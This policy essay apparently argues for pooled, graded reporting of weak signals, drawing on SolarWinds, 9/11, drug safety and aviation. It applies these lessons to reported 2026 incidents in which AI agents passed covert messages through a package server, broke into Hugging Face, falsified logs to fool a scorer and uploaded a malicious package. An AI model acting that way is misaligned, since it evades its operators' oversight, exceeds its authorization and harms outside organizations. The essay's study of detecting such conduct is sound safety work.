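The software company SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organizations used to monitor their networks. Intruders entered the company's systems in January 2019, and in February 2020 they began hiding malicious code in Orion updates, which went to nearly 18,000 customers. According to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), the US and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds learned of the hidden code from the security firm Mandiant in December 2020, after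 at least three other organizations had noticed its effects.

The most detailed account of what SolarWinds' staff knew is the *Amended Complaint* (2024) filed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which accused the company of misleading investors. No trial tested the allegations. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, as its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) records. The complaint does not name the customers, but *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (Desai, Kernisky and Magee, 2024) identifies them.

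The US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, installed SolarWinds's Orion software on a trial basis in May 2020. In June it told SolarWinds that the software was contacting websites for no known purpose. SolarWinds traced the contacts to a component called BusinessLayer but could not find the cause. One employee worried in a chat that there might be similar cases nobody had noticed. Timothy Brown, the head of security, thought the attacker might already be inside the customer's network or might be studying Orion for use in larger attacks.

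Volexity, a firm that investigates break-ins, had a second piece of evidence. In June and July it was dealing with an intrusion at a US think tank and, as SecurityWeek reported, deduced that the intruders had probably come in through the SolarWinds server. According to a statement quoted in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails at US Think Tank* (2020), Volexity felt unable to report the circumstances to SolarWinds because it did not know exactly how the intruders had got in. In July, then, SolarWinds knew only about the Trustee Program and Volexity only about the think tank. Volexity's standard for reporting was reasonable for a firm that did not want to accuse a supplier wrongly, but a pooling body that accepted unexplained observations could have received the report anyway.

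Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported the next incident in October. Its copy of Orion had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file, again through BusinessLayer. SolarWinds now had both reports, and according to the SEC, several employees remarked that they were similar. When Palo Alto's staff asked on a call whether SolarWinds had seen this behavior before, an employee said no, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds told the customer that the likely cause was a known flaw it had failed to patch, a decoy of the kind Turner described.

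The company's system for scoring incidents also made it harder to connect the two reports. Staff had to notify the chief executive of any incident scored 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 3, and a compromise affecting several customers was supposed to score at least 2. They scored both reports 0. According to the regulator, 0 meant "minimal", and staff treated the second report as affecting only one customer. Desai and colleagues describe 0 as the score for an event of undetermined nature. If both descriptions are accurate, the scale gave the same score to incidents staff could not yet identify and incidents they considered minimal.

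Two sightings this specific are much stronger evidence than two unexplained accounts. Suppose harmless causes produce a given oddity at one organization in 1,000 rather than one in ten. If coordination still produces it 30% of the time, each sighting multiplies the odds by 300, and two raise them from 1 to 10,000 to 9 to 1. No real figures exist for BusinessLayer, but the example shows why a few detailed reports can outweigh many vague ones. Connecting the two sightings in July would have been too late to keep the code out of the updates, but it could have shortened the intruders' time inside customers' networks by up to five months.

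### The warnings before September 11, 2001

In January 2000 the CIA watched several al Qaeda members meet in Kuala Lumpur, including Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, who later became September 11 hijackers. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, traces what each agency knew about the two men and about two other leads.

| Holder | What it had | Why the piece stayed separate |
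|---|---|---|
| CIA | Mihdhar's US visa; Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles; from January 2001, a source's identification of an organizer of the USS Cole bombing at the Kuala Lumpur meeting | It did not tell the FBI's Cole investigators, and requested watchlisting only in late August 2001 |
| National Security Agency | Intercepts linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East | Criminal investigators needed permission to see the reports |
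| FBI agents in New York working on the Cole bombing | Knowledge of that facility from an earlier case | They did not know that Mihdhar was linked to it |
| FBI office in Phoenix | A July memo on the number of people of investigative interest at Arizona flight schools | The headquarters managers it was addressed to did not see it before the attacks |
| FBI office in Minneapolis | Zacarias Moussaoui, arrested in August, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 | Headquarters thought the evidence too weak for a warrant to search his laptop |
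| Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist cooperating with investigators | The ability to recognize Moussaoui from camps in Afghanistan | The FBI learned this only after the attacks |

The people at a meeting in New York on June 11, 2001, had the first three holders' information between them. An FBI analyst showed the Cole investigators photographs from Kuala Lumpur. She had read the intercepts but believed she could not pass them on. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa, the flight to Los Angeles and the source's identification. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst had assumed he would speak up if he knew anything. Mihdhar received a new US visa two days later and landed in New York on July 4. The meeting resembles a hidden-profile experiment, except that secrecy rules,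 as well as conversational habits, kept people from sharing what only they knew.

On August 21 another FBI analyst found the cable about Hazmi's flight and saw at once what it meant. Hazmi and Mihdhar were on the watchlist three days later. The request to search for Mihdhar reached the New York office on August 28 marked "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The office gave the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Experienced Cole investigators wanted to help, but a misreading of the rules on sharing intelligence kept them out.

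These leads also competed for attention with many other warnings. The FBI's head of counterterrorism told the Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts studying the threat from Bin Ladin instead of two. Most of the summer's reports pointed to targets abroad, so the foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks overseas while the domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorist cells already in the country. Nobody was responsible for the threat of foreigners coming to attack inside the United States. When the CIA's director heard about Moussaoui on August 23, he regarded it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. *How to do it?*, a later chapter of the inquiry's report, concludes that nobody was firmly in charge of the case or able to draw on intelligence from across the government.

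The 9/11 Commission was cautious about what better sharing would have achieved. It did not believe that prompt action on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, though it thought the memo might have made headquarters take Moussaoui more seriously. It thought a larger search might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, who were using their real names, but that this would have required luck as well as skill.

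### The hindsight objection

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, raised the main objection to accounts like these in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She wrote that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes her and accepts the point. Anyone who already knows who the hijackers were can find their traces in the archive, but an analyst in August 2001 did not know which traces to look for. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that there were tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorist threats. He thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many.

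The objection is strong against blaming a person for missing one signal, but weaker against judging a system, because a system applies the same rule many times and its false alarms and misses can both be counted. In the example of 100 organizations, harmless situations outnumber real campaigns by 10,000 to 1. A pooling body that raised an alarm at 19 sightings would catch more than 99% of the real campaigns, but it would raise about 46 false alarms for each one it caught. If it waited for 25 sightings, it would miss about 11% of the campaigns but raise only about one false alarm for every seven it caught. Neither calculation requires knowing which campaign later became famous.

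Applying that test to 2001 would require records of the cases that came to nothing. The Phoenix agent reported an "inordinate number" of suspicious students but didn't say out of how many. The Federal Aviation Administration later said of Moussaoui that it was not unusual for Middle Easterners to attend American flight schools. These statements could both be true. Two of the agent's recommendations, to list the flight schools and to get visa information on their applicants, would have helped show how unusual the pattern was, but nobody acted on them.

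Writing down the warning signs in advance also protects against hindsight. The 9/11 Commission notes that after Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies developed methods for imagining how an attack might happen, identifying its telltale signs, collecting information on those signs, and preparing defenses. It found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analyzed how an aircraft might be used as a weapon or drawn up signs to look for. That criticism holds whether or not the signs would have appeared in time.

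The judge in the SolarWinds case asked for similar evidence about the system as a whole. Desai and colleagues report that he rejected the claim about the two incident scores partly because it relied on hindsight, and partly because two misclassified incidents alone did not show deficient controls. The regulator had not alleged that the scoring system was badly designed or frequently produced errors. To show either, it would have needed to look at how SolarWinds scored its other incidents, including those that proved harmless.

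## Setting the threshold for a report

SolarWinds staff had to tell the chief executive about any incident scored 2 or higher, and they scored both early warnings 0. Every reporting system has a threshold like this, and anomalies below it stay with the organization that noticed them. A high threshold is sensible for one company acting alone, because most of its weak signals are harmless. But a pooling body needs many weak signals, and a high threshold removes most of them before anyone can count them.

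### How a high threshold hides a real pattern

Suppose each of 40 organizations rates how suspicious its oddest observation of the week is. In an ordinary week, the ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A coordinated action raises the mean to 1 at every organization. No single organization could recognize the change, since about one in six ratings is above 1 in an ordinary week.

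If the organizations report ratings above 2, an average of 0.9 of them will report in an ordinary week (40 × 0.023) and 6.3 during the coordinated action (40 × 0.159), which is an easy difference to see. If they report only ratings above 3, the average during the action falls to 0.9, and there is a 40% chance (0.977⁴⁰) that nobody reports.

The pooling body also has to decide how many reports justify an alarm. For each reporting threshold, the table gives a reasonable number and the results.

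| Report ratings above | Reports in an ordinary week | Reports during coordination | Raise an alarm at | Coordinated weeks caught | Ordinary weeks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 20 | 13 reports | 99% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 4 reports | 90% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 report | 60% | 5% |

Here a strict threshold misses more coordinated weeks than a looser one and also causes more false alarms, because the body has to act on a single report. If it waited for two reports above 3, false alarms would almost disappear, but it would catch only 23% of the coordinated weeks. The best arrangement has no reporting threshold. If all 40 organizations sent their ratings and the body raised an alarm whenever the average exceeded 0.5, it would miss fewer than one coordinated week in a thousand, with equally few false alarms.

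The example makes detection easier by assuming that the action affects every organization. If it affected only four of the 40, the average number of reports above 2 would rise from 0.9 to about 1.5, which nobody would notice. The body would then have to find the four through an identifier that links their reports. A faulty software update could also raise all 40 ratings without any coordination.

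With a low threshold, the body has more harmless reports to read. If 10,000 organizations took part, it would receive about 14 a week with the threshold at 3, about 230 at 2 and nearly 1,600 at 1. Banking shows how large the volume of reports can get. US banks must tell the Treasury about transactions they find suspicious, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed how heavy fines for failing to report can make reports less useful, because banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they barely suspect, and investigators find it harder to tell which reports matter. A low threshold therefore works only if reports are quick to write and read, and if nobody files them mainly to avoid a fine.

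### What current rules make reportable

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
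- A catastrophic risk materializes. The laws set the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

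The European Union's AI Act requires two groups to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules on which it depends. A separate provision covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply.

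| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
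| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* and New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* give the deadlines in California and New York. New York's legislature amended its act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) traces the change to Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the original act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

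The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, does not require anyone to report, but its definitions cover a wider range of events. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which harm has occurred, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub that would accept reports of both. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents but finds no consensus on the term.

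None of these definitions was designed for weak signals. A New York report must state why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so the developer has to interpret an event before reporting it. The organizations in the invented invoice case would have no duty under the state laws, because a freight company, a software host and a library do not develop frontier models. They could still volunteer what they saw. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page from California's emergency services office, Cal OES, links to a confidential portal that also takes reports from the public. But the form is for critical safety incidents, and a librarian with three dozen odd links has no reason to think of using it.

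The deadlines would have mattered in the OpenAI case if the early signs had been reportable. California's 15-day limit, counted from the port sweep of June 27, would have expired on July 12, the day after agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. A 72-hour limit would have expired on June 30, and the EU's five-day limit on July 2. If the count had started on July 5, when OpenAI found the break-in to its package server, the California limit would have expired on July 20, the day the two companies made the connection anyway.

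A short deadline does not reduce the delay caused by slow detection, because the deadline is usually counted from when the developer discovers the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) puts the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, about two months before Anthropic found it. Most of the delay in telling the police therefore came before any of these deadlines would have started.

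### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quoted him in September 2026. It also quoted a spokesperson for the office, who said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The site reported that the law also did not cover the German wiki posts or the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

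The first three categories did not apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth came closer to applying. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might count as deception, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought it arguably fell outside the exception for tests, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because a break-in with little financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties.

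Evidence published in August slightly strengthens the case that deception occurred. METR and Redwood's investigators found that some agents had falsified their logs, but to fool an automated scorer rather than people. The condition about catastrophic risk remains in doubt. To apply it, the developer must also judge what an event means before outsiders have seen the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to produce the information needed for that judgment.

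OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better than anything in the California list. But GovAI points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Notifying the EU would not by itself have given another victim a hostname to search for. The EU threshold is also high for signals without visible damage. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places the German wiki episode below the AI Act's standard.

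### Changes proposed since July

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The legislative session was days from ending, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the notes that agents left on OpenAI's own package server in May, which exposed nobody else's information, or most of the posts on the German wiki.

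GovAI would go further and require reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behavior or a failed safeguard could then be reportable before any harm occurred. They would keep these reports light and use the narrow definitions only for more burdensome disclosures.

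In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defense official in charge of designing the process, Hoefer reports. The first detailed federal definitions came on October 16 in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies describe the practices as voluntary. They define a control incident as significant "uninstructed actions" by agents that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

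This threshold is much lower than California's. The notes in OpenAI's package server would qualify at least as a near miss, since the agents were passing messages through a channel meant for software. The definition suits developers but is hard for victims to apply. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, and a wiki owner looking at strange edits cannot know whether either of them did. The agencies advise developers to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders, but an outsider must first work out which developer to contact.

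The most developed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the first version and opened it for comment on August 4. They cite NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems as a precedent. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses confidentially, look for recurring failures, and publish recommendations, tests and detection rules.

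According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized. They would also report certain near misses. A member would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. It would notify affected organizations as soon as possible, and Cybersecurity Dive gives a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure.

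The draft addresses local explanations directly: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A member could not withhold a report because its agent had mistaken a real company for part of a simulation, as Claude did in some of Anthropic's tests. SAFE would therefore have covered the attacks on outside companies that California's law missed. Whether it would have covered the port sweep inside OpenAI's network depends on which near misses the final text includes.

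SAFE may add the most by collecting reports of near misses. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes the security executive Jacob Krell, who expects these to be the most valuable reports because an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely becomes news. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused most of the known incidents, were not in the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published the SAFE draft. In early September the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so its deadlines did not yet bind anyone.

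### Grading suspicion, as health departments do

Disease surveillance grades each case, which avoids having to choose between a high threshold and a low one. In 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Health Organization (WHO) used three grades. A person was a *suspected* case if they had a sudden high fever and had been in contact with a case, or if they had unexplained bleeding. A suspected case became *probable* once a clinician had evaluated it, or if the patient had died and had a known link to a confirmed case. Only a positive laboratory test made a case *confirmed*. Health workers could report and isolate a patient with a suspected case, then change the grade as evidence arrived. Laboratories confirmed a little over half of the roughly 28,600 cases eventually counted, so a system restricted to confirmed cases would have missed much of the epidemic.

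Suspected coordination among AI agents could have similar grades. Each grade in the draft below depends on evidence that a particular kind of observer can obtain.

| Grade | What the evidence must show | Who can usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | An anomaly that the organization cannot explain from its records, with at least one indicator from the list below | The organization that noticed it |
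| Probable | A suspected case that shares a distinctive linking identifier with another organization's report, or actions at two organizations that fit together, after a first check for a shared cause | The pooling body |
| Confirmed | Records showing that one agent's action depended on another's, or that the agents served a common end, without their operator's authorization | The operator or developer, preferably with an outside check |
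| Discarded | A record, and not merely a guess, that establishes another cause | Whoever holds the record |

The indicators come from the events of 2026 and the invented invoice case:

- An agent appears to have addressed text to other agents, such as answers to a task or instructions for using a shared account.
- An account, credential, plugin or storage area exists that nobody at the organization created.
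- Several accounts or sessions use the same unusual string, or ask for the same obscure or nonexistent item.
- An agent gets around a restriction by an indirect route, such as a link shortener or a relay program.
- An agent's log disagrees with a record that the agent could not alter.

A suspected case requires no harm, no known motive and no proof that an AI system was involved. "Cannot explain from its records" means that an assumed explanation is not enough. The freight company's administrator assumed a colleague had created the account. Under this definition, he would have to find the colleague or the ticket, and he would file a report if he found neither. The package host and the library would qualify because of the repeated string, and the pooling body would raise all three cases to probable when it matched "invsync-k7".

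OpenAI's team could have immediately graded the notes it saw around May 26 as "suspected." The company also held the agents' transcripts, so it could have confirmed unauthorized coordination more than six weeks before the breach and before anyone outside was hurt. On July 20, the shared Hugging Face credentials alone would have left the case at "suspected," and the private hostname of OpenAI's server would have raised it to "probable."

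The draft would also produce false leads and miss real cases. Twenty similar visa applications could meet the third indicator if they shared some unusual wording, and the State Department would have had to wait for Anthropic's logs before discarding the case. The malicious package that Claude uploaded to PyPI would probably have met none of the indicators, because it looked like the many others that PyPI removes. Confirming a case usually depends on the company whose agents are under suspicion, so a pooling body that waited for confirmation before warning anyone would give that company control over the warning.

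Nobody has measured how often ordinary faults would meet the definition of a suspected case. A few dozen organizations could find out in a small trial by applying the definition for a month and counting the ordinary faults that meet it. If there were more harmless cases than the analysts could read, the designers could drop the indicator that produced most of them. That would lose fewer real signals than raising the threshold for every kind of anomaly.

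Too few false alarms would also be a warning. The polio eradication program asks health workers to report every child under 15 with sudden limp paralysis, whatever they think caused it. The WHO expects a country to find at least one case a year per 100,000 children that turns out not to be polio, and treats a lower figure as a sign that the country is missing cases. Clinics also report when they have seen no cases, which supplies the denominator. A pooling body could do the same, and ask a large member that never reports a suspected case whether anyone there is checking for them.

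### Whether minor anomalies belong in mandatory reporting

There are reasonable arguments for leaving suspected cases out of the law. A duty to report anything suspicious is hard to define and so hard to enforce fairly, which was essentially Hochul's complaint. Fines as large as New York's would make this worse by encouraging the defensive reporting that Takáts described. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum there at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company can also escape a duty to report what it finds by looking less carefully. Arnold and Llerena warn of this where a law attaches reporting duties to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, and the same reasoning applies to the monitoring of agents.

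These objections are to compulsory reporting, and a separate voluntary channel avoids most of them. SAFE is one candidate, and the federal agencies' arrangement for receiving near misses is another. A third could operate across borders. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that in October Singapore's prime minister proposed a pilot for failures and near misses, with no timetable. But a voluntary channel receives reports only from organizations willing to use it, and SAFE's draft offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. Companies may prefer to choose what to publish. Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own framework in September, together with six more incidents.

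A law could instead require the count and leave the details voluntary. California already requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The same summary could state how many suspected cases the developer found, how many it discarded, and how much agent activity it monitored. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports of this kind, with anonymous or combined figures where necessary, because they take less effort and do not single out the company that looked hardest. Quarterly figures would be too slow to stop agents already active. For example, OpenAI's staff first saw the message board about 46 days before the breach. But the figures would give the pooling body a denominator and show which developers were finding anomalies but sending none to the voluntary channel.

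## Getting organizations to report

An organization that reports an anomaly pays the full cost of the report, while other organizations receive most of the benefit. Suppose 100 organizations share reports, and one report in 500 leads to a warning that saves them a combined $50 million, spread evenly. The average report is then worth $100,000 to the group but only $1,000 to its sender. Preparing it takes $3,000 of staff and lawyers' time, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $20 million lawsuit adds an expected $2,000. The sender therefore loses $4,000 on average, even though the report is worth twenty times its cost to the group.

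Legal immunity would save the sender $2,000, which is not enough to make reporting worthwhile. Combining immunity with a short form that cut the preparation cost to $500 would leave the sender $500 better off. A fine for not reporting could also work, but if only 1% of withheld reports were discovered, it would have to exceed $400,000. With these invented figures, the preparation cost deters the sender more than the legal risk does, but the legal risk for AI companies is probably much larger.

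### What disclosure cost AI companies in 2026

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A record that staff had noticed the agents' notes in May would be useful evidence for such a claim. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had already subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

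The California suit is about the attack, not OpenAI's decision to disclose its part in it, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. Staying silent might therefore not have protected OpenAI for long. But when no outsider knows about an unexplained anomaly, a lawyer deciding whether to release a record of it has good reason to keep it private.

Anthropic's experience in October was also discouraging. The company itself told the government about its model's visa applications, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force. The task force warned the whole industry, and its leaders wrote that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence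 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The complaint about delay had some basis, because months had passed between the first application and the disclosure. Even so, a company that had found the same thing and said nothing would have avoided the attention.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he concludes that they have not and blames product liability. Anyone who sues over a defective product must show harm, and an incident report is a written account of harm that a court can order the company to hand over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome. Many companies still collect bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information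 without describing it as harm.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to liability. This could make one company's products safer, but it would leave other organizations without the records they need for comparison. His advice to governments is more useful for pooling. He suggests they start with security incidents, because they have decades of practice coordinating security data and the politics are easier.

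### How much goes unreported

The best measurements of under-reporting come from drug safety. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each comparing the number of reactions in a reporting system with the number that a more thorough method found or estimated. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was lower, at 85%. The methods varied widely, so 94% is a rough guide, but even the lower rates imply that most reactions went unreported.

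*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa, Taracido and colleagues, 2023) examines the reasons for underreporting in 65 more recent studies. What the field calls ignorance, mainly the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, appeared in 86% of the studies. Lethargy, which includes lack of time, appeared in 85%, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion appeared in 45%. The most common obstacles were not legal, and a pooling body could reduce them with a short form and a clear statement that it wants unexplained observations.

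Under-reporting on this scale would make the alarm in the earlier example of 100 organizations much less accurate. In that example, an alarm set at 19 sightings caught nearly all real campaigns and went off in about 1 in 200 harmless situations. If only 6% of the organizations that saw the oddity reported it, a real campaign would produce an average of 1.8 reports instead of 30, and a harmless situation would produce 0.6 instead of 10. An alarm set at two reports would catch 54% of campaigns and go off in 12% of harmless situations. To regain roughly the original accuracy, the body would need about 2,000 organizations reporting at the same rate. Extra members would help less if the organizations closest to the misbehavior were the least willing to report.

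The United States requires drug manufacturers, but not doctors, to report adverse drug reactions. When a company learns of a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label, it has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It sends most other reports in periodic batches. As a result, manufacturers now supply the great majority of the FDA's reports, and a company cannot lawfully withhold what doctors and patients tell it. But the duty begins only when someone contacts the company, so it does little about doctors who never write in. Manufacturers' reports also tend to be less complete. Moore, Furberg, Mattison and colleagues (2016) examined the serious reports that the FDA received in 2014 and found that those from manufacturers lacked basic details, such as the patient's age, much more often than those sent directly to the agency.

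Under FDA rules, a manufacturer that reports a reaction to its drug does not admit that the drug caused it, and can still deny that it did. A similar rule would suit AI incidents well. It could require developers to forward complaints from outsiders, such as a wiki owner who notices strange edits, without conceding that their agents were responsible.

### Aviation's protected channel

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that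 could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event, with a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. At least two analysts read it. If they see an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it, without naming the reporter.
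3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to fill in missing details.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. It also removes names, employers and other details that could identify anyone.
5. The anonymous account goes into a public database.

The stamped strip gives the reporter limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within 10 days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a lack of competence, and nobody the FAA found in violation during the previous five years can use it. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. The waiver binds only the FAA, so an injured passenger can still sue.

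NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests that workers trust the arrangement. The system is better evidence for how to obtain reports than for how to measure a hazard, because the total does not show how many unsafe events went unreported. NASA also warns against using its counts to calculate how often an event happens.

Copying aviation's reporting program for AI agents would raise new problems, because aviation's immunity covers individuals, while the penalties in AI would mostly fall on companies. Under a separate program for airlines, the FAA forgoes penalties when an airline discloses an unintentional violation before the agency learns of it, stops it at once and fixes the cause. A version for AI with a 10-day limit would have given OpenAI until about June 5 to report the notes its team saw around May 26, six days before it began training the model that later did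 most of the attacking.

Anonymity is also harder to provide. Tens of thousands of pilots could have written a typical aviation report, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a description of the training run might identify one. But removing every identifying detail would defeat the purpose of pooling. The freight company's report, for example, is useful because it contains "invsync-k7". A pooling body should therefore store the reporter's identity separately and keep the agent's account names, credentials and hostnames in the report. When a hostname itself reveals the company, as OpenAI's did, cryptographic methods may allow a comparison without disclosing the hostname.

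### Sharing centers in finance and other sectors

Since the late 1990s, US industries have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centers, usually one per sector. Members send in details of attacks and receive other members' warnings, so they benefit directly from taking part. The centers differ in who pays for them and how close they are to regulators.

| Center | Who runs and funds it | Position toward government |
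|---|---|---|
| Finance (FS-ISAC, founded 1999) | A nonprofit, funded mainly by member firms | Separate from bank regulators; members can submit reports anonymously |
| Electricity (E-ISAC) | The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also enforces reliability standards for the power grid | Rules keep the center's information away from enforcement staff |
| State and local government (MS-ISAC) | The nonprofit Center for Internet Security, with federal money until September 2025 and membership fees since | Had to change its funding when a federal agency withdrew support |

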